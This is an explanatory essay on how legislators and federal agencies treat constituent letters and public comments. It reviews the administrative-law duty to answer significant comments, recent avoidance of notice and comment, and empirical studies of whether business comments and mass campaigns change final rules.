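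Similar wording lowered the first rating by 0.49 points and the second by 0.46, both statistically significant differences. It did not change how representative the letters seemed. Aides apparently discounted similar letters for some other reason, perhaps because they took less effort to send.

The sender's identity also mattered. Among aides who imagined letters from employees of a large local company, 62% considered them very or somewhat representative of constituents' opinions, compared with 34% for letters from ordinary constituents and 29% for letters from members of a nonprofit citizens' group. Hertel-Fernandez and colleagues caution that each group of aides had only 17 to 36 people and that they had not registered their hypotheses in advance. If the result holds, a company that gets its workers to write has an advantage that an environmental group can't gain by wording its letters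 better.

This experiment is better evidence than the foundation's surveys, because the aides rated one set of letters without being asked to compare form letters with personal ones. But the letters were imaginary, and the aides predicted their own behavior. The New Hampshire and Michigan experiments measured real votes, but they compared contact with no contact rather than personal letters with form letters.

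Testing form letters against personal ones on real votes would be difficult. Suppose a researcher sent form letters to half of New Hampshire's 424 legislators and personal letters to the other half, and about half of all the legislators voted yes. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference, the true gap in yes votes between the two groups would have to be about 14 percentage points, which is more than the entire estimated effect of the Michigan calls. An experiment able to detect a realistic difference would have to combine many votes or several legislatures.

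### What effort tells a legislator

There is also a theoretical reason to expect personal letters to count for more. A legislator can't see how much a voter cares about a bill, and anyone can say they care deeply. Spending half an hour writing a letter is more convincing, because people who care only slightly won't bother. Economists call this kind of action a costly signal.

Suppose a legislator receives 500 form messages that took a minute each and 20 letters on the other side that took half an hour each. The messages took about eight hours in total and the letters took ten, so the total effort is similar. The legislator wants to know how many people in the district will base their vote on this issue. The percentages below are invented to show the reasoning.

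| | 500 one-minute messages | 20 half-hour letters |
|---|---|---|
| Share of senders who will vote on this issue | 1% | 50% |
| Senders who will vote on this issue | 5 | 10 |
| Share of such voters who sent a message | 1 in 2 | 1 in 100 |
| Such voters in the whole district | 10 | 1,000 |

The first two rows show the standard argument that the letters come from fewer people, but from twice as many whose votes are at stake. The last two rows matter more. An advocacy group has already emailed its supporters and made it easy to respond, so its 500 messages may include half of the people who care most. If the letter writers acted on their own, they probably represent many others who felt the same but didn't write.

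Both steps can fail. If more than 2% of the form senders would vote on the issue, those voters outnumber the determined letter writers. And if an organiser recruited all 20 letter writers at a workshop, they may not represent a thousand others who stayed silent. A legislator should therefore want to know how the letters came about as well as how long they took to write.

Emails now take so little effort to send that their volume is no longer a reliable sign of how much constituents care. In *How the Flattened Costs of Grassroots Lobbying Affect Legislator Responsiveness*, Cluverius argues that legislators must instead rely on whether they trust the source. AI may also make personal letters a less reliable sign by reducing the effort needed to write them.

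A personal letter can also be useful for what it contains, however little effort it took. The nurse's letter would be worth reading even if she had dictated it in two minutes, provided the facts about her hospital were true. The Congressional Management Foundation's *Citizen-Centric Advocacy*, which draws on surveys from 2004 to 2015, reports that 91% of staff said it would be helpful to learn how a bill would affect their district or state, but only 9% received this information frequently. In the Public Affairs Council's *High-Volume Messaging ‘No Longer Works’*, Cluverius says legislators already have people to explain policy to them and want to know how it affects a constituent's own life.

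### When volume could still win

Form messages have an advantage when an office only counts its mail, which is most likely when it gets too much to read closely. If an aide tells an undecided member that the mail is 500 to 20 for one side, the 500 form messages will count for more than the 20 personal letters, however good the letters are.

A larger number of letters may also help more with getting an issue noticed than with deciding a vote. In the experiment with senior aides, going from 2 letters to 20 raised the likelihood of aides mentioning them by 0.92 points, and going from 20 to 200 added 0.44, though the second gain was only borderline significant. The weight aides would give the letters in their advice rose by 0.55 points between 2 and 20 letters, but by only 0.15 between 20 and 200, which could easily be chance.

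If the effects of number and wording simply add up, these results suggest that 20 differently worded letters would be roughly as likely to get a mention as 200 similar ones, and would carry somewhat more weight in the aide's advice. The margins of error are wide enough to reverse either result. But for a campaign that can get either 200 people to click or 20 to write their own letters, the 20 letters look at least as good.

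LegBranch's *Legislative staff are spending an increasing amount of time on constituent services* suggests that mass campaigns may also be effective partly because they burden offices. An office that can't get through its other work has a reason to settle the issue or make a public statement. But it could also filter the messages out, which is easy when they all have the same text.

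## What must an agency do with a comment, and may it count them?

Unlike a legislator, a federal agency must consider relevant comments and answer significant ones, though it doesn't have to do what commenters ask. One well-argued comment can put a rule at risk in court, while 10,000 copies of a form letter may create no more risk than a single copy.

### Where the duty to answer comes from

The Administrative Procedure Act requires an agency to accept "written data, views, or arguments", to consider "the relevant matter presented" and to publish a short statement of the rule's basis and purpose. The Act does not explicitly require the agency to reply to comments. *Good Cause for Goodness' Sake*, a note in the Michigan Law Review, points out that judges added that duty in the 1970s and 1980s.

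One of the main cases is *United States v. Nova Scotia Food Products*, which a federal appeals court decided in 1977. To prevent botulism, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had set minimum temperatures, heating times and salt levels for smoked fish. A commenter warned that the process would make smoked whitefish impossible to sell, and the FDA never replied. The court held the rule invalid for most smoked whitefish. It said the FDA could put public health ahead of the industry's survival, but had to show that it had considered that trade-off.

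The Supreme Court set the general test for whether an agency's decision is arbitrary in *Motor Vehicle Manufacturers Association v. State Farm* (1983). The government had required carmakers to fit either airbags or automatic seatbelts. Most manufacturers planned to use belts that passengers could easily detach, so the road safety agency concluded that the requirement might achieve little and dropped it. The Court ruled against the agency because the agency had never considered requiring airbags alone. *The Future of the Duty to Engage in Reasoned Decision-Making* (The Regulatory Review, 2026) summarises the ruling as requiring an agency to examine the relevant data and rationally connect the facts to its decision. A rule normally fails if the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem, contradicted its own evidence or relied on factors that Congress did not intend it to consider. Judges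 are not supposed to replace the agency's policy with one they prefer.

For decades, courts treated an unanswered comment mainly as a sign that an agency's reasoning was arbitrary. In *Perez v. Mortg. Bankers Ass'n* (2015), the Supreme Court described answering as a separate procedural duty, writing that an agency "must consider and respond to significant comments". This was a passing remark in a case about another issue. But Levin (2025), in *The Duty to Respond to Rulemaking Comments*, finds that lower courts have followed it without hesitation, and four conservative justices relied on it in a 2022 dissent.

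### How a comment becomes a legal risk

A comment can threaten a rule in four steps, most of which Levin describes:

1. **Someone raises a significant point.** Courts usually require that the point is relevant and that the agency would have to change the rule if it accepted it. The agency can ignore points that are obscure, purely speculative or buried in a long document.
2. **The agency fails to answer it properly.** One reply in the preamble can cover many comments, but a bare statement that the agency considered everything is no longer enough.
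3. **Someone sues.** The challenger can generally use a point that any commenter raised. But the rule must threaten the challenger with a concrete injury, and having a comment ignored is probably not enough.
4. **A court finds the agency's reasoning inadequate.** It can suspend the rule, strike it down or send it back. The agency may then be able to adopt the same rule with a better explanation.

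In the space heater example, a manufacturer might comment that the six-month deadline is too short because only two laboratories can certify the tip-over switches. Together they can test 40 models a month, and 600 models need testing, so certification would take 15 months. If the manufacturer attached letters from both laboratories, the agency would have to extend the deadline or explain why it can still work, perhaps because a third laboratory is about to open. If it didn't respond, the manufacturer could argue in court that the agency ignored an important aspect of the problem.

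Suppose 10,000 people send a form letter that calls six months unfair and asks for twelve, but doesn't explain why six months is too short. The agency can answer all of them in a sentence or two, for example by saying that a longer delay would lead to more fires. According to Levin, ACUS advised agencies in 2011 that nobody has to read each copy of an identical comment. If the form letter had included the laboratory figures, the agency would have had to answer them, even if it had received only one copy.

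Real comments are often harder to classify. Two appeals courts disagreed about a single comment on a Treasury regulation governing tax deductions for landowners who permanently give up development rights for conservation. The New York Land Conservancy had warned that a provision on dividing the proceeds if the arrangement ended might discourage donors. In 2021, one court held that Treasury had answered too briefly. The next year, the other held that the comment was too general to need an answer because it didn't explain how the provision would discourage donors. A commenter who wants a reply is therefore safer spelling out each step of the argument.

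A single comment can lead a court to suspend a rule, as in *Ohio v. EPA* (2024). The EPA had written a plan to limit air pollution that drifted from 23 states into their neighbors, but legal disputes then removed about half of those states from the plan. The Supreme Court suspended it because the EPA had probably failed to give a reasoned answer to the objection that the plan might not be cost-effective with fewer states. Four dissenting justices argued that only one comment in a huge docket had raised the point, ambiguously at best, and that the supposed error had probably made no difference to the EPA's decision.

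This system favours commenters who can afford lawyers and technical experts. In *Beyond Notice-and-Comment*, Holm and Goodwin (2025) describe their earlier study of comments on five energy and environmental proposals. Individuals mostly sent mass comments with little new information, while organised groups sent very long ones that seemed designed to build a record for a lawsuit. Holm and Goodwin, who work for an advocacy group that wants more public participation, argue that courts rarely penalise agencies for ignoring accounts of a community's experience, so agencies have less reason to look for them.

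A comment that creates a legal risk for the agency may still not change the rule, because the agency can often remove the risk by writing a better answer. Even if a challenger wins in court, the agency may only lengthen the preamble, although the delay can be worth a lot to a company that would otherwise have had to pay to comply.

### Are mass comments votes?

Epstein, Heidt and Farina argue in *The Value of Words* (2014) that mass comments are in effect votes, which an agency may not follow. The legal argument is that an agency must decide on the grounds its statute allows, and a form letter that only expresses support or opposition shows only that one more person holds that view. If the agency followed the side with more comments, it would be relying on a factor that Congress did not intend it to consider, which *State Farm* forbids. The law professor Stuart Benjamin wrote in 2006 that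 he knew of no statute directing an agency to consider the public's views.

Comments from ordinary people can still be useful under this position. *The value of words* identifies several ways their stories can serve as evidence, such as by revealing unintended consequences. For example, a heater owner might write that the new switch cuts the power whenever the heater stands on thick carpet, which the agency's engineers may not know.

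The law professor Nina Mendelson replies that many rules involve choices about values, which data alone can't settle. In The Regulatory Review's *Democracy, Rulemaking, and Outpourings of Comments*, she gives the example of the Bureau of Land Management, which must balance recreation and scenic, scientific and historical values against logging and mining on public land. Similarly, one issue in a 2010 disability rule was how much having an accessible bathroom nearby matters to the dignity of wheelchair users. Mendelson agrees that rulemaking is not a referendum, but she argues that agencies should consider what people want and answer them, even if only briefly.

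The Administrative Procedure Act supports her on the basic point. It lists "views" alongside data and arguments, so an agency can't discard a comment merely because it expresses one. But the agency only has to consider relevant matter, and relevance depends on the statute that authorizes the rule. The Supreme Court held in 2001 that the EPA may not consider cost when it sets national air quality standards, so a million comments calling a standard too expensive could not justify weakening it. An agency managing public land, however, has to weigh the value of scenery against that of timber, and what people value is part of that decision.

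Public opposition can also be evidence about whether a rule will work. In the 1970s, the government let carmakers meet a safety standard with a device that stopped a car from starting until the occupants fastened their seatbelts. Drivers hated it, and Congress banned the requirement in 1974. An agency considering something similar would have a practical reason to find out how people felt about it.

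None of this establishes that the number of comments is a good measure of public opinion. Commenters, like people who write to Congress, are not a representative sample. Let $s$ be the share of the public that supports a proposal, and let $r_1$ and $r_0$ be the rates at which supporters and opponents comment. Then

$$\frac{\text{comments in favor}}{\text{comments against}} = \frac{s}{1-s} \times \frac{r_1}{r_0}$$

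Suppose 95,000 of 100,000 comments favor a proposal, but only 40% of the country's roughly 260 million adults support it. This would happen if about one supporter in 1,100 commented and one opponent in 31,000, making supporters 28.5 times as likely to comment. An advocacy group with a large mailing list could easily produce that difference. The agency can't work out the share of adults who support the proposal from the comments unless it knows how the two rates compare, and it never does. Fake comments would make the count even less informative.

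Mendelson argues that comments from individuals make the process more representative than one dominated by industry. That is probably true of the range of views an agency hears. It is a good reason to read the comments but not to count them, because a count favours whichever side organises best.

But an agency doesn't always need a representative sample. If 5,000 wheelchair users write that they avoid buildings without an accessible bathroom nearby, the problem is real for them, whatever the rest of the public thinks. Mendelson suggests that a large number of comments can alert an agency to strong resistance or widespread misunderstanding. When the Transportation Department was considering switches for turning off airbags, many people wrote that they wanted to be able to disable them, often because of largely unfounded fears. The department held focus groups and chose a public information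 campaign over widespread deactivation. The comments seem to have changed what the department did, though the writers didn't get what they asked for.

An agency may count comments, publish the totals and treat a large number as a reason to investigate. It can't justify a rule just by showing that most comments favored it. Where the statute leaves the agency a choice about values, the agency can give weight to public preferences, but it still needs reasons that fit the statute and the evidence.

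Courts can enforce this only by reading the agency's explanation. Suppose officials have two defensible options, choose one because more commenters favored it, and write a preamble that discusses only costs and benefits. A court would probably uphold the rule without learning that the number of comments had influenced the choice.

### Rules that take effect without prior comment

The duty to answer comments does little for the public if an agency issues its rule before accepting comments, which agencies can do in several ways.

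| Type of rule | When it takes effect | When people can comment | What an objection can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | After the agency has considered comments | Before the final rule | Require an answer, and perhaps lead to a change |
| Direct final rule | On a set date, if nobody objects | After publication, usually before it takes effect | Make the agency withdraw the rule and start the ordinary process |
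| Interim final rule | Immediately | Afterwards | Lead the agency to amend a rule already in force |
| Final rule without notice | Usually immediately | Usually never | Nothing, unless someone sues |

Agencies use direct final rules for changes they expect nobody to oppose. If even one adverse comment arrives, the agency should withdraw the rule and propose it in the ordinary way, whereas no number of comments can by itself stop an ordinary proposal. But the objector gains only time and a proper comment period, because the agency can propose the same text again.

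Agencies may not always withdraw a direct final rule promptly after receiving adverse comments. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Access Denied* (2025) covers six federal departments and agencies from January 20 to July 31, 2025. Its figures imply that they issued about 58 direct final rules. They delayed the effective dates of 12 because of adverse comments. By September, they had not changed or repealed any of the 12 because of the comments, although they were still considering some of them.

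Comments on an interim final rule arrive after the rule is in force and the agency has committed itself to it. An appeals court struck down one final rule partly because the agencies had made no changes after taking comments on the interim version, which suggested to the judges that the agencies had not kept an open mind. The Supreme Court reversed that decision in *Little Sisters of the Poor v. Pennsylvania* (2020) and rejected the open-mind test. Levin thinks agencies should still have to answer significant comments on interim rules, but many of these rules never reach that stage. Hart-Curran and Kranz cite research from 2020 that found agencies had never finalised about 60% of the interim rules they had issued since the early 1990s.

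### How agencies have avoided comment since 2025

Starting in February 2025, the White House issued directives telling agencies to identify regulations that conflicted with recent Supreme Court decisions and repeal them without notice and comment. It argued that comment on an unlawful rule is unnecessary, so agencies would have "good cause" to skip it. Courts have traditionally accepted good cause mainly in emergencies, or where an agency had no choice to make, such as when a court had already struck down the rule. Under the directives, agencies would decide for themselves that a rule was unlawful. Hart-Curran and Kranz found that few agencies had yet relied on this theory.

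Agencies have used other justifications more often. In April 2025, the Energy Department repealed a limit on water flow from showerheads and gave the president's order as its only reason. In July, the EPA used an interim final rule to extend deadlines for oil and gas companies to control methane and other emissions, arguing that the change was too small to need prior comment.

The Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group opposed to the rollbacks, counted 182 final rules that bypassed the standard comment process, about 31% of the 591 that the six agencies issued. The Transportation Department issued 83 of the 182. More than half of the 182 accepted no comments. Agencies cited good cause for nearly two-thirds and gave no reason for a quarter.

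The 31% figure doesn't by itself show that agencies skip comment more often than they used to. *Federal Rulemaking* (2012), a report by Congress's audit office, GAO, found that agencies had published no proposal for about 35% of major rules and 44% of other rules between 2003 and 2010. The two counts aren't directly comparable, because GAO covered the whole government, including many routine administrative rules, while the Union of Concerned Scientists chose six agencies and included delays to rules that had not yet taken effect.

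Agencies' use of the exceptions is better evidence of a change. In February 2025, the White House's environmental council withdrew government-wide regulations on environmental reviews through an interim final rule, which drew more than 108,000 comments. Four departments then issued interim rules removing or changing their own regulations before the council had addressed those comments. Dudley and Hay (2025) also warned in *No Comment* that the administration might be bypassing established practices for public input. Their concern is notable because Dudley ran the White House's regulatory review office under President George W. Bush.

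The administration has also tried to get rid of rules through the courts. In November 2025, the EPA stopped defending its own 2024 limit on fine particle pollution and asked an appeals court to strike it down, which would spare the agency from repealing it through rulemaking. In January 2026, the same court, facing a similar request, refused to strike down parts of a drinking water rule before considering the case in full.

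Courts have issued mixed rulings on agencies' claims that they could skip comment. In February 2026, the Justice Department issued an interim rule under which many people facing deportation would have lost their appeals by default. The department argued that it could skip comment under exceptions for internal procedure and foreign affairs. A federal district court in Washington rejected both arguments for the rule's main changes and struck those changes down. It reasoned that the foreign affairs argument would exempt almost any immigration rule. The government has appealed.

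A July 2026 ruling will make such challenges harder to win. In July 2025, the EPA used an interim final rule to delay new pollution requirements for iron and steel plants. Environmental groups sued, but the plants had already had five months of delay when the EPA issued a final version in December. The federal appeals court in Washington then dismissed the challenge to the interim rule in *Clean Air Council v. EPA*. The judges wrote that even if the agency had lacked good cause, they could offer no meaningful relief now that it had taken comments and issued a final rule.

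An agency can therefore partly achieve its aims with an unlawful interim rule if it finalises the rule before a court decides. Levin argues that challengers should ask a court to block an interim rule as soon as it appears. That worked in the *Little Sisters* dispute, where a court order kept the interim rule from taking effect during the case.

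## How often do comments change a rule, and whose comments?

When agencies take comments before finishing a rule, they change something on a substantial minority of the points people raise. The figure was 42% in the Mercatus Center's study of high-impact rules. Businesses seem to get more of these changes than other commenters do, although researchers disagree about how many more. Agencies also rewrite many requirements that nobody seems to have commented on, so comments probably explain only a small part of how rules change.

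### Business comments and the 42% figure

Much of the debate goes back to *A Bias Towards Business?* (Yackee and Yackee, 2006). *Who Gets Heeded?* (Fan and Yao, 2026) summarises it as finding that business commenters influenced the content of final rules and other commenters did not. Earlier researchers had found little sign of disproportionate business influence, according to *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026).

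Fan and Yao object that studies of this kind treat a whole rule as one outcome, although a rule may contain hundreds of separate requirements. An agency might loosen one deadline for a trade association and tighten an emissions limit for an environmental group, and a single score for the rule would hide both changes. The agency may also have changed the rule for its own reasons rather than in response to comments.

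Stuart Shapiro, who wrote the Mercatus study, looked at individual issues instead. He identified 708 issues that commenters had raised about 12 rules from seven agencies. Each rule had an economic impact of at least $100 million. The agencies agreed with some kinds of comments more often than others.

| Kind of comment | Agency agreed |
|---|---|
| Asked for clearer wording | 54% |
| Asked for a substantive change | 38% |
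| Made an economic argument | 29% |
| Made a legal argument | 14% |

The overall 42% overstates how often commenters get a different policy, because it includes clarifications of confusing sentences, which require an agency to give up very little. The 38% for substantive requests is closer, but it still measures how often commenters got what they asked for, and the agency may have already planned some of those concessions.

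Agencies rejected 65% of requests for stricter rules and 59% of requests for looser ones. Businesses usually want looser rules, so Yackee and Yackee's result would suggest a much larger gap. But the percentages don't separate requests by who made them, and agencies may accept requests for looser rules more often when they come from businesses.

Issues raised by several commenters were no more likely to lead to a change than issues raised by only one, though they got longer replies. With only 12 rules in the sample, one or two unusual agencies could have shifted any of these results.

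### Why agencies cite comments that they reject

Legal arguments got the longest replies in Shapiro's study but the fewest changes. In *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026), Alexander Love found a similar gap between acknowledgment and influence on a much larger scale, across 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. About two-thirds of agencies' citations of comments came with no change to the rule's binding text, the part people have to obey.

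Agencies often cite comments they then reject, particularly those from well-resourced groups. According to Tran and colleagues, Love's explanation is that agencies do this to build a record they can defend in court while keeping control of the policy. In the space heater example, the agency could cite the manufacturer's laboratory figures, answer them and keep the six-month deadline.

This would also explain why well-resourced groups get so many of these citations. They can afford to sue, so leaving their objections unanswered is riskier. Measuring influence by counting citations would then overestimate the influence of the groups most likely to go to court.

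The agency may already have planned some of the changes in the other third of citations, so those citations are not necessarily all cases of influence. A commenter who helped persuade the agency to keep its proposal would be counted among the citations without a change.

The content of an agency's reply is a better guide to a comment's influence than the citation alone. *DOCKET* (Spangher, Peale and colleagues, 2026) collected 42.3 million comments submitted to 44 agencies between 2016 and 2026 and used language models to match them with the agencies' replies and final rules. Agencies agreed with 25% of the comments they answered, partly agreed with 11% and disagreed with 35%. Most of the rest got a neutral or unclear reply. Among comments on provisions that the agency had added or modified, the new text contained the commenter's wording 74% of the time when the agency had agreed with the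 comment and 2.6% of the time when it had disagreed.

So an agency that writes "we agree" has usually changed something. Spangher and colleagues found that 36% of answered comments won at least partial agreement, which is close to Love's third and Shapiro's 38%. The similarity may be a coincidence, because Love counted citations and Shapiro counted issues, not answered comments. None of these figures measures an ordinary comment's chance of success. Spangher and colleagues, for example, could link only about 18% of all comments to any reply.

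### Which requirements did the EPA revise?

Fan and Yao tried to find out whether the parts of a rule that attract comments are the parts that change. They analysed 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings between 2010 and 2022, choosing some rulemakings at random and adding others that had attracted unusual attention. The method had three steps:

1. Software split each proposed rule into separate requirements, such as a deadline, an emissions limit or a reporting duty. This produced 12,243 requirements from 29 of the rulemakings.
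2. A language model decided which comments addressed which requirements, and whether they supported or opposed them.
3. Software compared each proposed requirement with the final rule and classified it as unchanged, edited, substantively modified or dropped. Fan and Yao counted the last three as revisions.

Commenters addressed only 684 of the requirements, or 5.6%, and 168 received comments from five or more people. The EPA revised 69.0% of those 168, compared with 51.5% of the rest. A gap that large is very unlikely to be due to chance. Form letters don't explain it either, because the gap grew slightly when Fan and Yao counted each group of near-identical comments as one.

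But rules differ in how much they change overall. When Fan and Yao compared requirements only with others in the same rulemaking, the estimated odds of revision were 1.54 times as high for heavily commented ones (95% interval 0.83 to 2.87). If other requirements had a 51.5% chance of revision, heavily commented ones would have about a 62% chance (range 47% to 75%). The effect could be large, zero or slightly negative.

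The two invented rules below show how a gap can appear even when comments have no effect. The agency rewrites most of the contested rule and much less of the quiet one, and within each rule it treats all requirements alike.

| Requirements revised | Contested rule | Quiet rule | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heavily commented | 16 of 20 (80%) | 2 of 5 (40%) | 18 of 25 (72%) |
| Others | 64 of 80 (80%) | 38 of 95 (40%) | 102 of 175 (58%) |

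The combined figures have a 14-point gap only because most of the heavily commented requirements are in the rule the agency was rewriting anyway. A lawsuit or White House review might have caused the rewrite, and the controversy behind it might also have attracted the comments.

Whether commenters supported or opposed a requirement made no clear difference either. The EPA revised 62.3% of requirements with at least one opponent and 68.3% of those with at least one supporter. Some requirements had both, which blurs the comparison, but if the EPA had simply counted votes, it should have revised requirements more often where people objected.

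These results are evidence against the common beliefs that an agency revises whatever attracts the most opposition and that comments are the main reason rules change. Even if the EPA had revised every requirement that one to four people addressed, about 90% of its revisions would still have been to requirements that no matched comment addressed.

The results don't rule out that a good comment can change a particular requirement. Fan and Yao recorded whether the EPA revised a requirement, not whether it moved in the direction commenters wanted. If opponents of a six-month deadline got twelve months and supporters of a nine-month deadline saw it cut to three, both would count as revisions. Requirements with opponents and requirements with supporters could therefore be revised equally often even if the EPA had done exactly what one side asked every time.

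The data also probably underrepresent detailed comments. About 57% of the comments in the EPA's dockets consist only of an attachment, and many organisations submit long technical letters this way. Fan and Yao recovered the text of 1,634 attachments, about 2% of the comments they analysed. An industry association may therefore have written a 100-page letter about a requirement that appears to have attracted no comments.

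The link between heavy commenting and revision may have changed over time. In rules proposed between 2010 and 2012, the EPA revised 87% of heavily commented requirements and 52% of the others. In rules proposed between 2019 and 2022, the figures were 17% and 35%. But the later group had only four rulemakings and 12 heavily commented requirements, far too few to conclude that the agency stopped taking comments into account.

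### What regulators want and who supplies it

Topazian and colleagues surveyed 115 former EPA regulators, who said they valued comments that contained data and technical recommendations, according to Tran and colleagues. Like congressional staff, these regulators have a reason to give an answer that makes them look good, but agencies also need data to defend their rules in court.

The quality of a comment seems to matter more than the political rank of its sender, at least for getting cited. *Why Comment?* (Kinnard, 2026) examines comments that members of Congress sent to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets. The SEC was no more responsive to committee chairs or members of the majority party than to other members, but it responded more to higher-quality comments. Kinnard measured responsiveness by citations in the final rules, which would not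 capture any influence through other channels, such as a phone call from a powerful senator.

Individuals and organisations tend to make different kinds of arguments. Holm and Goodwin classify these with a scheme that the political scientists Bruce Williams and Albert Matheny published in 1995. "Managerial" arguments rely on technical expertise, "pluralist" arguments weigh competing interests, and "communitarian" arguments describe how a policy fits a community's history and way of life, often through stories. On the heater rule, an engineer might send failure rates for tip-over switches. A trade association might compare the cost of new switches with the number of fires they would prevent. A tenant might explain that everyone in her building uses space heaters because the landlord won't repair the boiler.

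Large companies and national advocacy groups are good at making arguments like the engineer's and the trade association's, but most individuals can only make one like the tenant's. Agencies have the least legal reason to answer an argument like hers, though it may contain a fact that the engineers need. For example, if a higher price would lead people in her building to keep their old heaters, the rule will prevent fewer fires than the agency expects.

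Spangher and colleagues found a similar division across federal agencies. Industry focused mainly on economic arguments (63%) and law firms on legal ones (67%). Individuals wrote mostly about the environment (35%), health (20%) and fairness (12%). Only 0.2% of their arguments were mainly about scientific or technical evidence, compared with 15% for industry. Still, nearly one in ten comments from individuals contained specialist knowledge, such as a discussion of a specific provision or statute.

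Better arguments may therefore explain why businesses succeed, but Shapiro's figures complicate that explanation. Agencies agreed with only 29% of economic comments and 14% of legal ones, the two kinds that businesses and their lawyers specialise in. A legal objection may still work as a threat to sue even when the agency rejects it, making the agency more willing to compromise on something else. Libgober and Rashin found that most comments on high-stakes financial rules supplied information and few threatened to involve the courts or Congress, but a bank with a large legal department may not need to mention that it could sue.

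Carpenter and colleagues studied more than 260,000 comments on financial regulations after the 2008 crisis. They think wealthier organisations succeed largely because they can bring more legal and technical knowledge to a rule. The Regulatory Review's *When Money Talks, Agencies Listen* describes the study.

### How large is the business advantage?

The strongest recent evidence of business influence comes from *Comments that Count* (Du, Huang and colleagues, 2026), which examined more than 6,600 letters to the SEC on 25 rules about how companies are run. Of the letters from public companies, 96% were pro-management, meaning they favored less oversight of executives or more freedom for them. For every material change in a final rule, the researchers checked which letters the SEC had cited in discussing the change, and whether the change matched what the letter writers had requested.

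Company letters received 69% more citations than letters from academics. They were also followed by more favourable changes, about one extra for every three letters after subtracting unfavourable changes. The advantage remained after controlling for the letters' length and sophistication. The researchers suggest that the SEC gives companies' letters more weight because companies have the resources to sue.

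Du and colleagues also tried to rule out planned concessions. If investors had known that the SEC would soften its proposals, the final rules should not have moved share prices. But when the SEC cited a company's pro-management letter alongside a pro-management change, the company's shares lost about 0.7% relative to the market over three days, while shares of companies without such a success gained about 0.7%. Investors apparently had not expected the changes and thought they were bad for shareholders.

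This test can only show that investors were surprised. A concession that an agency had planned in secret, as in the heater example, would surprise them too.

A larger study of the SEC found a much smaller advantage for companies at the comment stage. *Who Really Shapes SEC Rules?*, a CLS Blue Sky Blog post by Downing, Pündrich and Voelcker, summarises their use of a language model to compare more than 65,000 letters with 417 rules proposed between 1995 and 2024. Companies' views matched the SEC's draft 64% of the time, compared with 39% for retail investors (individuals who buy shares). On the same question, companies were 7.9 percentage points more likely than the average commenter to agree with the draft. Among provisions the SEC later adopted, their advantage was only 1.2 points.

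Much of the companies' advantage therefore existed before the SEC opened the rule for comment. Private meetings may partly explain this. About 15% of companies' responses came from writers who had also met SEC officials, compared with 1% of retail investors' responses. Companies that had meetings were more likely to agree with the draft, but companies may also seek meetings on rules where the SEC already agrees with them. *Meetings, Comments, and the Distributive Politics of Rulemaking* (Libgober 2020) likewise found that regulated companies use both meetings and comments more than other groups do.

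The two SEC studies got different results partly because they measured different things. Du and colleagues counted changes on governance rules, which companies mostly wanted to weaken. Downing and colleagues measured agreement with the text on all kinds of rules, including provisions that companies had liked from the start. If a company gets one unwelcome clause removed from a rule it otherwise supports, that is one success by Du's method, but the company's overall agreement with the rule hardly changes.

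Downing and colleagues found that the SEC cited academics, lawyers and auditors far more often than their influence on the final text would predict. They think the SEC does this to justify its decisions. The finding supports Love's view that citations serve the agency's purposes. It also weakens Du's measure, because Du can attribute a change to a letter only if the SEC chose to cite it.

In a study of about 350 rules from some 90 agencies, Maraam Dwidar found no special advantage for business. She told Grossmann in an interview that she used plagiarism-detection software to find phrases that final rules shared with comments signed by several groups. Coalitions of different kinds of organisations, such as a company and a civil liberties group, had more of their language in the final rule. Having business members or more money was not associated with more shared language.

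This contradicts Yackee and Yackee less than it seems to, because Dwidar studied only joint comments, and businesses were among the groups least likely to sign one. Her result concerns whether adding a business helps a coalition, not whether a company succeeds when it comments alone. Shared wording is also an imperfect measure, since an agency can adopt an idea in its own words, or copy a definition and reject everything else.

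### Requirements that disappear

The studies disagree most about how often agencies drop what they propose. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, compared 954 pairs of proposed and final rules and found that 32% of requirements survived in recognisable form. About 13,700 disappeared, and about 2,050 reappeared in modified form. Leahey concludes that agencies mostly select from a long list of possible requirements and seldom edit individual ones. Fan and Yao, however, classified only 1.6% of EPA requirements as dropped.

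Differences in their software probably explain much of this gap. Leahey's program matched sentences by their grammatical parts, so it could count a thoroughly reworded requirement as dropped. Fan and Yao's program scored how similar the two texts were overall, and counted a requirement as dropped only if nothing in the final rule came reasonably close to it. When Fan and Yao made one change, accepting only matches in the same numbered section, the share of requirements counted as substantively modified rose from 27% to 62%, because the EPA often renumbers sections that it keeps.

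If Leahey's figure is roughly right, lobbying groups can easily get what they ask for by chance. A group that asked an agency to delete a randomly chosen requirement would often find it removed or changed beyond recognition.

Comments may still help remove provisions. In the SEC data, retail investors' views matched the outcome most often when the agency dropped a provision. Downing and colleagues suggest that dropping an unpopular provision is easier and legally safer than rewriting it. Fan and Yao found nothing similar at the EPA, where none of the 210 dropped requirements had attracted five or more commenters. But they studied only rulemakings that produced a final rule, so their sample would not include any proposal that comments had persuaded the EPA to abandon.

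## Do mass comment campaigns move the final rule?

Researchers have found little evidence that mass comment campaigns change the text of federal rules. In one comparison, the EPA's final rules matched the requests in form letters less often than those in organisations' own comments. Public-interest coalitions that run campaigns also get less of what they want than those that don't. But advocacy groups often campaign when they expect to lose, so even a campaign that helped could look like a failure. Campaigns may also delay a rule or persuade an agency to abandon it, which a comparison of the proposed and final text would miss.

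### How the EPA treats campaigns

Most campaigns aimed at the EPA under President Obama came from groups that broadly agreed with it. In a Brookings study, Potter examined 359 rules the agency proposed between 2007 and 2014 and found campaigns on 57 of them. Advocacy groups ran three and a half times as many campaigns as industry did, and theirs were more than twice as large on average. In 57% of all campaigns, the senders asked the EPA to finalise the rule as proposed, and in another 30% they asked for a stricter one.

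*Lost in the flood?* (Balla, Beck and colleagues, 2022) examined 1,049 campaigns on 22 EPA rules between 2012 and 2017. The EPA mentioned campaigns in its responses but cited them at lower rates than other comments. Its final rules generally did not match the changes commenters had requested, especially when campaigns had requested them. The researchers conclude that legal duties matter more to the agency than political pressure, because form letters contain little of the "relevant matter" it has to consider.

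An earlier version of the study covered 21 rules and ended in 2016. It compared 720 mass comment campaigns with 417 comments that companies and other organisations had written themselves. GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* (2019) describes the results.

| Earlier version, 21 rules | Campaigns | Organisations' own comments |
|---|---|---|
| EPA acknowledged the comment | 81% | 79% |
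| Average number of references to it | 3 | 14 |
| Requested changes matched actual changes | 26% | 42% |

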